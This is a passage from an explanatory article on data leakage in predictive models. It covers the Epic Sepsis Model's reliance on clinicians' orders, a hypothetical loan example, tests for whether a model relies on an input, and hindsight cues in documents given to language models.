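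Whether such effort is worthwhile depends on the input. *TWICE* had dated clinical notes by the time of the service they described, and for 10.15% of them that time was before the note existed. Moving every note to the time when staff first filed it lowered a simpler comparison model's average AUROC only from 0.8444 to 0.8434, about the difference between two training runs of the same model. The model received only each note's type, not its text, so the notes could leak little information. The same dating error would matter far more for a language model that reads the text.

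## Inputs that record what the human expert already suspects

Information recorded before the outcome can still be useless to the person who receives the prediction if it only reflects what that person already suspects. Suppose a doctor suspects at 10:00 that a patient has a serious infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:20 a warning system that uses those orders as inputs raises the patient's risk score, and at 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The system appears to have given 40 minutes' warning, but the score rose because of the doctor's own orders and gave the doctor no new information.

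The time-separation rule would allow a sepsis model to use antibiotic orders that were in the record before the sepsis criteria were met. Lasko and colleagues, however, count information about treatment, such as starting antibiotics for sepsis, as a subtle kind of leak. Whether it is a leak depends on the system's purpose. A manager forecasting how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tomorrow can reasonably use every antibiotic order. A system meant to alert doctors to patients they do not yet suspect of having sepsis cannot reasonably use those orders, because the decision it should inform comes before the order.

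Unlike most of the leaks described so far, this fault also persists after deployment. A model that relies on final billing codes will do badly on a ward, but one that relies on doctors' orders can score as well there as it did on past data, because doctors still place orders there. Running the second model live with its scores hidden would therefore not expose its reliance on those orders.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

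The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports a statement by Epic's chief executive that the company's medical-records software serves 54% of patients in the United States. The original version of the model uses a form of logistic regression to calculate a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

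Epic built its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher quoted in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, objected that this trained the model to predict when clinicians recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so clinicians' behaviour shaped both the target and the information used to predict it.

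Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Ötles and colleagues (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021) measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis that never relied on billing codes alone. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have added little for the other 660.

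### Scores from before any sign of treatment

The 2021 test still counted scores from after doctors had begun to act, as long as the patient did not yet meet the definition of sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of excluding those scores, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020. Of these, 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

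The researchers treated four kinds of order as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score before a given cutoff time and calculated how well those scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

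| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| all scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 figure includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it doesn't measure how well the model gives early warning. The 0.62 figure comes from the usual kind of test and is close to the 2021 result. Before any sign of treatment, the model did no better than guessing.

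The result also depended on which order set the cutoff. The AUROC was 0.61 for scores before fluids were ordered and 0.53 for scores before a blood culture was ordered. The University of Michigan's press release misleadingly describes the 0.53 as the model giving higher scores to 53% of the patients who got sepsis, but an AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients. The 0.53 is consistent with the 0.47, which comes from stopping at whichever of the four orders came first.

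### Less information or fewer hints

One objection is that any model would do worse with an earlier cutoff, because less has happened to the patient and less is in the record. The sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

Kamran and colleagues addressed this by dividing the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders they had when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the sepsis criteria were met, so a shortage of orders cannot easily explain the whole drop. But the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose, which suggests that the shortage explains some of the drop.

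Their comparison with a simpler model is more informative. They trained that model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not on clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the simpler model didn't use orders, its drop of 0.09 is a rough estimate of how much predicting earlier lowers AUROC. That leaves about 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop that might come from reliance on orders.

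This is only modest evidence that the model was copying doctors' suspicions, because neither check altered the orders in a patient's record to see whether the score changed. The practical finding is much stronger, because a model that can't rank patients before doctors suspect sepsis, whatever the reason, is no use for early warning.

The value of 0.47 may also be too low, because the test used each patient's highest score. Do and colleagues found that this lowers a model's result when patients without sepsis have longer records. In the Michigan data, half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. If the test included scores from the whole stays of patients without sepsis, this could have pushed the result below 0.5. It would have lowered the simpler model's result in a similar way, so the comparison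 between the two is still somewhat informative.

Michigan may also have been a difficult setting for the model. A study of nine hospitals found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Epic's replies and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, arguing that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team but not for attending doctors and nurses, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The threshold affects the number of false alarms, but it cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on any single threshold. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's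 recommended range.

Epic's better point was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. A warning is most useful for these patients. But to find them, staff would have had to deal with alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each patient. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

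In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. In company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

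Those figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for scores from before sepsis. The range fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture were counted. Among the sepsis patients it flagged, the median warning time before that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the health systems. The new version also outperformed the old one on the same patients at every site, both on scores from before sepsis and on scores from before clinicians recognised it.

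In a second evaluation, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States. Excluding scores generated after a blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study dated Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so there should have been few such scores to exclude.

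Under another of that study's definitions, which dates sepsis from signs of inflammation and organ failure, the same exclusion lowered the AUROC only slightly from 0.94. For Sepsis-3, however, counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of that drop may reflect a change in which patients the test included, since a measure of the model's precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

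Hospital records do not directly show who had an infection, so researchers using the Sepsis-3 label infer it from whether staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised is therefore labelled as not having had it. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out untreated cases. Their test can show that the model identified sepsis before clinicians who eventually noticed it, but not that it finds patients whom clinicians would have missed altogether.

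The new version was also sending alerts during their study. An alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that would qualify the patient as a sepsis case. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The silent run at Mass General Brigham did not have this problem.

High scores per patient can also hide poor performance on individual alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, without training it on local data. Using one score per patient, they got an AUROC of 0.86. When they tested how well each hourly prediction identified sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts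 for every true one.

They attribute part of the gap to short visits. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The older Michigan data had the reverse situation, so the difference between 0.47 and 0.80 or more is not a good measure of how much Epic improved its model. The comparison of both versions on the same patients is better evidence that the new one is an improvement.

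### Whether an echo can still help patients

An alert that repeats one clinician's suspicion might still help if someone else needs to act on it. A doctor may order a lactate test and then get called away, and an alert could prompt a nurse or pharmacist to get the antibiotics started. In Kamran and colleagues' data, lactate was the first sign of suspicion in 47.1% of cases and antibiotics in 23.7%, so someone often suspects sepsis before anyone has ordered treatment.

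A fair test for this use would count every score before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, even if a doctor had already ordered a diagnostic test. On that test, the original model's AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. The same researchers cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which using the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics for patients with sepsis.

How a hospital organises its response also matters. Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare* quotes a STAT report that one health system had about 30 false alarms for every true one. The tool became useful only after the hospital moved it from ordinary clinicians to a dedicated team, which watched the scores and contacted colleagues when a patient seemed to be in danger.

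A model can also do harm if its scores rise mainly when somebody already suspects sepsis. A patient whom nobody suspects of having it will tend to have a low score, which may reassure staff.

The outcome studies are encouraging but weak. An earlier before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after one hospital introduced an alert based on the original model. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no patient did better.

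A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, covers 101,138 encounters at one health system. It compares outcomes during four months when clinicians could see Epic's sepsis scores with the outcomes expected without the scores, as predicted by statistical models trained on the preceding 14 months. Mortality was 1.21% against an expected 1.82%, and 43.5% of patients received antibiotics against an expected 47.0%.

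The fall in antibiotic use is at least some evidence against the fear that false alarms lead to overtreatment. But the fall in mortality seems too large for the alert to explain. It equals a third of all expected inpatient deaths, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all the deaths involving sepsis. Something else probably changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients. The study also had no comparison group from the same months.

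### Blood-pressure drugs and "new" hypertension

Treatment can also reveal a condition that a patient has but that is not yet in their record. In 2018 Chengyin Ye and colleagues published a model that used health records from across Maine to predict who would develop hypertension (high blood pressure) within the next year, with an AUROC of 0.870. According to UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a teaching page that uses the model as an exercise, it had 80 inputs and was already in use in Maine.

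In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) examined the ranking of model inputs in the appendix of a hypertension prediction study. Five of the top six inputs were common blood-pressure drugs, including lisinopril and amlodipine. The researchers argued that the model might be finding people who already had hypertension but lacked the diagnosis in their records. Kapoor and Narayanan later used the hypertension study as their example of a model with an illegitimate input.

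The objection to using the prescriptions is that the doctor who prescribed the drug already knows what the model would tell them. Timing is not the problem, because the prescriptions were in the record before the prediction. The target is also the first recorded diagnosis rather than the onset of the disease, which may have come long before.

The criticism is persuasive, but the ranking alone does not prove it. Several of these drugs also treat other conditions, such as heart failure, and some patients who take them may develop hypertension only later. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues did not have a corrected result for the hypertension model and asked its developers to provide one. They did show the effect in a model predicting which COVID-19 patients would need intensive care, where removing mechanical ventilation from the inputs lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64. Including ventilation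 is a more obvious fault, though, because it usually starts after the patient has entered intensive care.

A model that finds undiagnosed hypertension from prescriptions could still help a health agency complete its records. It would need a different description, and its AUROC would not be evidence that it can predict the disease in healthy people.

### When such inputs are acceptable

In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual advice, which they call the "no time machine rule", is not enough to settle these cases. They accept that some label leakage is appropriate and ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of a model's predictions before deciding whether an input is a problem.

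In sepsis prediction, cadence matters because a model that scores patients every 15 minutes will keep scoring them after treatment begins, while one that makes a single prediction on arrival will have few doctors' orders among its inputs. Perspective matters because an order gives no new information to the doctor who wrote it but may be new to a team monitoring the whole hospital. Applicability concerns which patients the prediction is for. If it is only for patients whom nobody is treating yet, developers should exclude scores from after treatment starts when they test the model, and hospitals could also stop the alerts once treatment starts.

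Whether a model should use an input can therefore depend on what the model is meant to predict, even when the data stay the same. For example, a model that predicts which patients already on antibiotics for suspected sepsis will get worse can legitimately use the antibiotic orders, because its users know about the treatment and want to know how those patients will do.

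## What it means to rely on an input, and the tests that show it

If a hospital decides that its sepsis warnings should not depend on antibiotic orders, it still has to find out whether they do. A decision system relies on a piece of information if changing only that information about a case would change the decision. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence. Because this dependence is a fact about the system, the data alone cannot establish it.

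Other findings are easy to mistake for reliance. An input can be present and correlate strongly with the target while the model gets the same information from somewhere else. An input can also raise the average score without changing most individual decisions. A model can also rely on an input that does not improve its score, for instance because it fitted a chance pattern in its training cases.

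Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, report on a system that may have left predictive columns unused. The system makes predictions in an unfamiliar database from labelled examples, without retraining. They gave the examples extra columns calculated from the labels, but left these columns out of the cases the system had to predict. If the system relied on the columns, it should do worse on those cases.

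On two tasks from the rel-event database, adding three such columns to the main table lowered the macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight) from 0.674 to 0.500. On two tasks from the rel-avito database, the score stayed at 0.478, even though a decision tree, a much simpler model, could predict the answers from the same columns. The system already did badly on the rel-avito tasks without the added columns, so Upendra and colleagues do not treat the unchanged score as evidence that it resists leakage. A system that gave nearly every case the same answer would also show no change.

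### A loan model with a leaked field

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans, of which 100 ended in default. One field, "collections contact", gives the date the collections department contacted the borrower. It has an entry for 90 of the borrowers who defaulted and 9 of those who did not. A model that flags every loan with an entry flags 99 loans, 90 of them correctly, and has an AUROC of 0.945.

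The lender wants to use the model when deciding whether to approve a loan. At that point nobody has chased the applicant for missed payments, so the field is always empty and the model flags nobody. Its accuracy would still be 90%, because 90% of borrowers repay. A lender who watched only accuracy might not notice that the model had stopped working.

LeDataSciFi's *Data Leakage Defined*, a teaching page, gives a less obvious version of this example. The loan records include the ID of the employee who last dealt with the customer, and that employee may be a specialist in troubled loans. The ID then predicts default, but it adds no new information, because the lender assigned the specialist after seeing some other sign of trouble.

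Suppose the records also have a "collections status" field, with entries for the same 99 loans, and a second model flags a loan if either field has an entry. It makes the same decisions on past loans as the first model, but several tests give different results for the two.

| What the analyst does | Model with one field | Model with both fields |
|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | 99 flags, 90 correct | 99 flags, 90 correct |
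| blanks one field | no flags | 99 flags, 90 correct |
| shuffles one field among the loans | 99 flags, about 10 correct | about 188 flags, 91 correct |
| removes one field and retrains | no inputs left | 99 flags, 90 correct |
| blanks both fields | does not apply | no flags |
| uses the data as they stood at approval | no flags | no flags |

### Inspecting the data

Rosset and colleagues describe three ways to detect leakage: exploring the data with an open mind, looking critically at the model's results, and getting close to real use as early as possible.

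In open-ended exploration, the analyst looks through the data with few preconceptions and asks where any odd pattern came from. The team found both of the 2008 contest leaks this way. Nobody would normally put a patient number into a cancer model, so an analyst who checked only the obvious inputs would have missed the patient-number leak. The method depends on the analyst's curiosity and knowledge, and the team was "by no means certain" that it had found every leak in the two contests. Exploration also cannot show whether or how a model uses a pattern.

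The *bioLeak* software can do part of this work. It scores each field by how well that field alone separates the outcomes, and by default it flags any field with a score equivalent to an AUROC of 0.95 or more. In simulations where the ordinary inputs carried no information, it flagged a slightly noisy copy of the outcome in all 50 runs. It never flagged fields containing the average outcome for each patient or laboratory batch, although both leaked the outcome. In a test on 2,015 ovarian-cancer samples, it also missed a noisier copy of the outcome with an AUROC of 0.77.

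A second scan in the same package checks all the fields together. In the simulations, it raised an alarm in 74% of the runs with a planted leak and 6% of those without one. But once the data contained some real predictors, it raised an alarm in every run, including those without a leak, because it measures whether the fields predict the outcome, which legitimate inputs also do.

An analyst who already suspects a field can train a model on that field alone. In the loan example, this gives the AUROC of 0.945, so the field evidently predicts default well. The test does not show whether the lender's full model uses the field, or whether it should. It can also underrate a field that matters only in combination with another, like the missing diagnosis codes in the pneumonia contest.

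### Results that are too good

As a second approach, Rosset and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how well a reasonable model should do, then investigating any model that does much better or worse. Without such an expectation, the analyst can compare several methods on the same task.

Their example is the pneumonia contest, where AUROC jumped from 0.80 to 0.88 after a small change in how the model treated the number of diagnosis codes. The size of the jump was suspicious in itself. The improvement also implied that the chance of pneumonia did not rise or fall steadily with the number of codes, which is medically odd. They think a careful comparison of the two models would probably have exposed the leak if exploration had not already done so.

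Knowledge of the subject can provide a basis for the expected accuracy. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* discusses a widely reported paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. Earlier studies had found hits hard to predict, and the high accuracy turned out to be the result of leakage.

This approach works best for crude leaks. Ghani, Walsh and Wang point out in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* that a stand-in for the outcome is easy to spot when it produces perfect performance and harder to spot when it is only approximate. In the ovarian-cancer test, adding three leaky fields raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.810, and neither figure would look strange in a published paper. A surprisingly high score can also be genuine, so it is a reason to investigate rather than evidence of reliance on any particular input.

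### Changing the input to a trained model

The most direct test of reliance keeps the trained model fixed, changes the information and checks whether the output changes.

One test of reliance is to shuffle a field, so that each case gets the value of some other case. The values remain realistic but are no longer connected to the outcome. In the one-field loan model, the number of correct flags falls from 90 to about 10, which is what flagging 99 loans at random would achieve. Analysts usually report the average loss in score. They should also count changed decisions, because some changes raise the score and others lower it, so they can cancel out in the average.

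Shuffling the outcomes instead of a field tests whether the model predicts better than chance, not whether it relies on a leak. In *bioLeak*'s simulations, this test gave a significant result for 84.2% of datasets that contained real predictors and no leak.

Another way is to blank the field. This is simple, but a blank is also a value, and a model may react to the blank itself. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, an audit of eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they kept the questions the same but replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, three of the systems answered no or declined to answer when asked whether a finding was present. One of them replied 1,562 times that it could not answer because there was no chest. These systems react to a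 missing X-ray, but this doesn't establish that their answers about real X-rays depended on the signs of disease in them.

The audit's better test was to swap in an X-ray from another patient, who had either the same label for the finding in question or the opposite one.

| System | Correct answers that changed, same label | Correct answers that changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| four systems that used the image | 18–26% | 48–60% |
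| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med received the image but answered yes to every question. The four systems in the top row responded to the finding, since they changed far more answers when the label changed. But they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray supported the opposite answer, so on many questions their correct answers did not depend on the finding being visible.

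A model can rely on an input without getting useful information from it. Mistral-Small's answers depended on which X-ray it received but hardly at all on whether that X-ray showed the finding. Its accuracy on all the questions was 46.6%, below the 52.0% it would have got by always answering no.

### Attribution scores

Testing many fields one at a time is slow, so analysts often use attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the credit for the model's output. Upendra and colleagues used one called integrated gradients. For a model $F$, an actual input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ (all zeros in their experiment), the score of input $i$ is

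$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method moves the whole input gradually from the baseline to its actual value, measures at each step how sensitive the output is to input $i$, and adds up the results. It scores every column at once.

The method worked well for identifying columns that might be leaky. On all five tasks, a leaky column in the main table had a better than 90% chance of outranking a randomly chosen legitimate column. But this was also true for rel-avito, where the leaky columns had no measurable effect on the system's score. This may be because the researchers calculated the ranking scores with a simpler stand-in for the part of the system that makes the final prediction, and the stand-in used columns that the real system did not.

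Deleting the highest-ranked columns is risky. With all 20 leaky columns present in rel-event, removing the flagged columns raised macro-F1 only from 0.517 to 0.546, compared with 0.674 for clean data. When the researchers instead put three leaky columns in a neighbouring table, the leak did no harm, but removing the flagged columns lowered macro-F1 from 0.688 to 0.561 because most of them were legitimate.

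### Retraining without the field

The analyst can also delete a field, retrain the model in the same way and compare the scores. *bioLeak*'s documentation gives an example with simulated data on 40 patients, each measured three times. With inputs that were pure noise, the AUROC was 0.54. Adding a field with each patient's average outcome raised it to 0.92.

The comparison is informative only if nothing else changes. In the ovarian-cancer test, a careful analysis had an AUROC of 0.610 and a careless one 0.810, but the leaky fields accounted for less than half of the difference. Dropping a step that preselected genes raised the AUROC by 0.072, and letting samples from the same study appear in both training and test data added 0.035. The leaky fields then added 0.093. Making the changes in another order would probably alter these shares.

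Retraining a model without a field measures how much that field adds to what the other fields already provide. The result describes the new model, and the one in use might respond quite differently if the field were removed. A large drop in the score also does not show that the field was prohibited, since removing a useful, permitted one lowers the score too.

### Inputs without the relevant content

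With images and text, which have no columns to delete, researchers can remove the part that should contain the answer and check whether a model still does well.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) is an early example. It tested models on deciding how the truth of one sentence bears on the truth of another, but showed them only the second sentence, which should make the task impossible. On six of ten datasets, the models significantly outperformed always giving the most common answer. The likely clues were irregularities in word choice and grammar. A model that reads both sentences could get much of its score from the same clues, but this test does not show that it does.

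In *Mask of truth*, which used 93,203 chest X-rays, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained some models on images in which a black rectangle covered the lungs. These models still had AUROCs of at least 0.85 for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. Simple models given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the angle of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, respectively. So the image outside the rectangle contained a good deal of information about the diagnosis.

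That result concerns the images, so to learn about ordinary models, the researchers took models trained on complete X-rays and tested them on altered ones. For all five conditions, the models did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. This is much better evidence of reliance on the surroundings, but the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, which may itself confuse the models. Some of what lies outside the lungs is also relevant, since fluid may be visible at their edges and one of the five conditions was an enlarged heart.

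More reassuringly, the same researchers found that models performed worse without the optic disc, the small area at the back of the eye that doctors use to diagnose glaucoma. Models trained and tested on eye photographs with the disc covered had AUROCs of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on how it was covered, compared with 0.68 for complete photographs.

A model's score with an input removed depends heavily on the mix of test questions. Lotfinia and colleagues gave a medical language model the questions without any X-rays, and it answered 55.3% correctly, beating two of the systems that received the images. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, but it mostly answered yes, and always answering yes would have scored 100% on those questions. When the researchers gave equal weight to present and absent findings, its accuracy was 49.4%, no better than chance.

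### How proxies hide reliance

In the two-field loan model, blanking either "collections contact" or "collections status" alone changes no decisions, because the other field still triggers every flag. An analyst who checks the fields one at a time will conclude that the model uses neither, although together they determine every decision. Retraining without one field misleads the analyst in the same way.

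Shuffling one field reveals something here because it puts entries on loans that had none, which creates about 89 extra flags. But an analyst who measured only how many defaults the model caught would see 91 instead of 90 and might well miss the change.

Upendra and colleagues warn that redundant leaks can mask one another in tests that shuffle or remove one column at a time. Attribution has a related weakness, because columns with similar information may split the credit. When the researchers put 20 leaky columns into a third database, the detector flagged only five.

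A proper test has to change every copy of the information together, because reliance is defined in terms of a piece of information, not a column. Blanking both loan fields does remove every flag.

Finding all the copies is difficult. One method is to predict the suspect field from the others, as Perlich and colleagues did when they predicted patient-number ranges from mammogram measurements. If this works, a proxy is available, but the model may not use it. Proxies can also be combinations that nobody designed, as ACORA's inputs probably were in the pneumonia contest. ACORA scored the same with or without the field that marked the leak, so that comparison alone would suggest that the leak did not matter.

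Partial proxies are harder to test than exact copies. Suppose a law forbids a lender from using an applicant's sex, so the lender deletes that column but keeps the applicant's work history. Blanking the work history would remove legitimate information about income as well as clues to sex. Changing only the part that reflects sex would require knowing how the applicant's career would have gone if they had been the other sex. The loan records don't contain that information, so any test has to assume something about how sex and work history are connected.

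### Earlier data and live data

To test for temporal leakage, the analyst can rebuild the inputs as they stood at an earlier time and run the same model on them. With the data as they stood at approval, the loan model flags nobody. The earlier cutoffs that Kamran and colleagues used for the Epic Sepsis Model served a similar purpose. A drop in performance shows that the model depended on information that arrived between the two times, though some of it may be legitimate.

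Moving the cutoff will not expose a leak from the way cases were chosen, as in the breast-cancer contest. Ghani and colleagues give another example, in which a model is trained only on people who received a social service in the next three months.

*A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) also suggests comparing results from a random split of the data with results from a split by time, and comparing the model under test with one deliberately given information from after the decision. The paper treats a large difference in performance as a possible sign of leakage. That makes sense for the first comparison, but for the second a small difference seems more worrying, because it could mean that the supposedly clean model already has the later information.

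An auditor can find some timing faults by comparing timestamps, without using a model. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) examines a benchmark for forecasting how networks change that had two such faults. The benchmark released totals for a period before that period had ended, and it let predictions use events that had the same timestamp as the prediction.

*KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on money-laundering detection, automates the search for such faults with property-based testing. The developer states a rule, here that no input may use information from after the payment, and a program generates many cases to try to break it. The tests found defects that review had missed.

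A method of selecting data that shows no leak when tested may still leak later. According to *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a method of selecting electricity-market data can leak in one season but not another, and this can change abruptly when the clocks change or a data supplier alters its processing. The paper recommends auditing past data using their timestamps, recording new data as they arrive, and reporting both.

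The third approach that Rosset and colleagues describe also includes recording data as they arrive. They advise developers to talk to future users, look at the data feeds that the finished system will use, and run the model early under real conditions. Such a run can be silent, with the predictions hidden from users, as in the infection study by Ötles and colleagues.

A silent run would expose the loan model on the first day, because a model that used to flag about one loan in ten would flag none, and the lender would not have to wait for any defaults. A leak that only weakened the predictions would take longer to find, perhaps years for loans. A live run can also catch inputs that reach the database too late, which Ghani and colleagues list among the common faults. It will not catch an input that is still available after deployment, such as a doctor's order or an applicant's sex.

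### Finding leaks in code

Some leaks are visible in the program that prepares the data. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that analyzes such programs without running them. The tool traces each dataset to the point where the program trains or tests a model. It treats operations that handle each row separately as safe and those that combine rows as suspect, because they can carry information from test cases into training cases.

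The tool was 92.9% accurate in the researchers' evaluation, and it found leakage in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. It checks for test cases in the training data, training and test data that were prepared together, and repeated use of the same test set to choose between models. It does not check for label leakage, because that requires understanding what the data mean. The loan model would pass because its code doesn't show when the collections department fills in a field.

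Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector 2.0*, added this analysis and automatic repairs to a popular code editor. They relied on the earlier accuracy figure instead of measuring their own. The repair for a reused test set only inserts a placeholder for loading a new one, so the developer still has to find the data.

Language models can look for a wider range of faults. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) used one to detect leakage in research that AI systems had carried out. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 45.5% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 80.0% of the time when it had the code and the logs of what the system had done, which readers of a published paper usually don't have.

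In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), an AI coding agent wrote new input fields for a set of prediction tasks. The researchers read the agent's log, told the agent to check its own work, and found two fields meant to summarise the past week's outcomes. When the prediction date fell mid-week, they could include outcomes from later that week. Yang and colleagues' tool was not designed to find this kind of fault, because the error lies in what the dates mean for the task.

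### Evidence of reliance and evidence of illegitimacy

Only tests that change the input to a fixed model can establish reliance. The analyst can swap, shuffle or blank the information, or remove part of an image. These tests work only if the analyst changes every copy of the information and uses a replacement that doesn't itself affect the output. If the output changes, the model relied on something the analyst changed, but if it stays the same, the model may still be relying on the information through a proxy. Inspection, single-field models and attribution scores can suggest which inputs to test, and retraining shows what an input adds to a new model.

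These tests don't establish that an input is off limits. Suppose the loan records had a field for defaults on earlier loans, with entries for the same 99 borrowers. Blanking or shuffling it would have the same effect as doing so to "collections contact". But the lender would know about earlier defaults at approval and could properly use them. The two fields differ in when and why somebody made the entries, which can't be determined from the model's behaviour.

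Evidence that a model should not use a field has to come from timestamps, how people collected the data, the system's purpose, and the rules that apply to the system. This evidence does not depend on whether the model actually uses the field.

A live trial comes closest to showing both that a model relies on an input and that the input is unavailable when the decision is made. If the model stops flagging applicants when it is run at approval, it must have depended on something missing at that point. But the trial does not identify the missing input, and a smaller decline could have another cause, such as a change in the applicants or a technical failure. A model that keeps performing well may still rely on information that is available but forbidden. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence about where the information came from and how the model's output changes when that information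 changes.

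## Hindsight cues in the documents a language model is given

A hindsight cue is any detail in a document that reveals to a language model how a case turned out. An auditor can blank a suspect column in a table, but a document can reveal the outcome without having a field for it. Some cues are phrases, such as "the settlement required him to pay", that a careful reader could find and delete. Others come from the writer's choice of facts, or from a sentence that an editor added to an old web page after the event. Dates also help less than they do in a database. A hospital system may record when staff stored each laboratory value, but a web page typically has one date for the whole text and doesn't show which sentences were added later.

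A language model may also have learned an outcome from its training text, which is a separate problem that deleting cues from the documents does not fix. Researchers can rule it out by choosing events from after the training cutoff. Any cues in the documents remain, and researchers can study them on their own because any information the model has about the outcome must have come from what it was given.

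### Facts selected after the decision

To test whether a model can predict court rulings, researchers often give it the "facts" section of a published judgment and remove the ruling. But the court wrote that section after deciding the case. Medvedeva and McBride criticise this practice in *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023).

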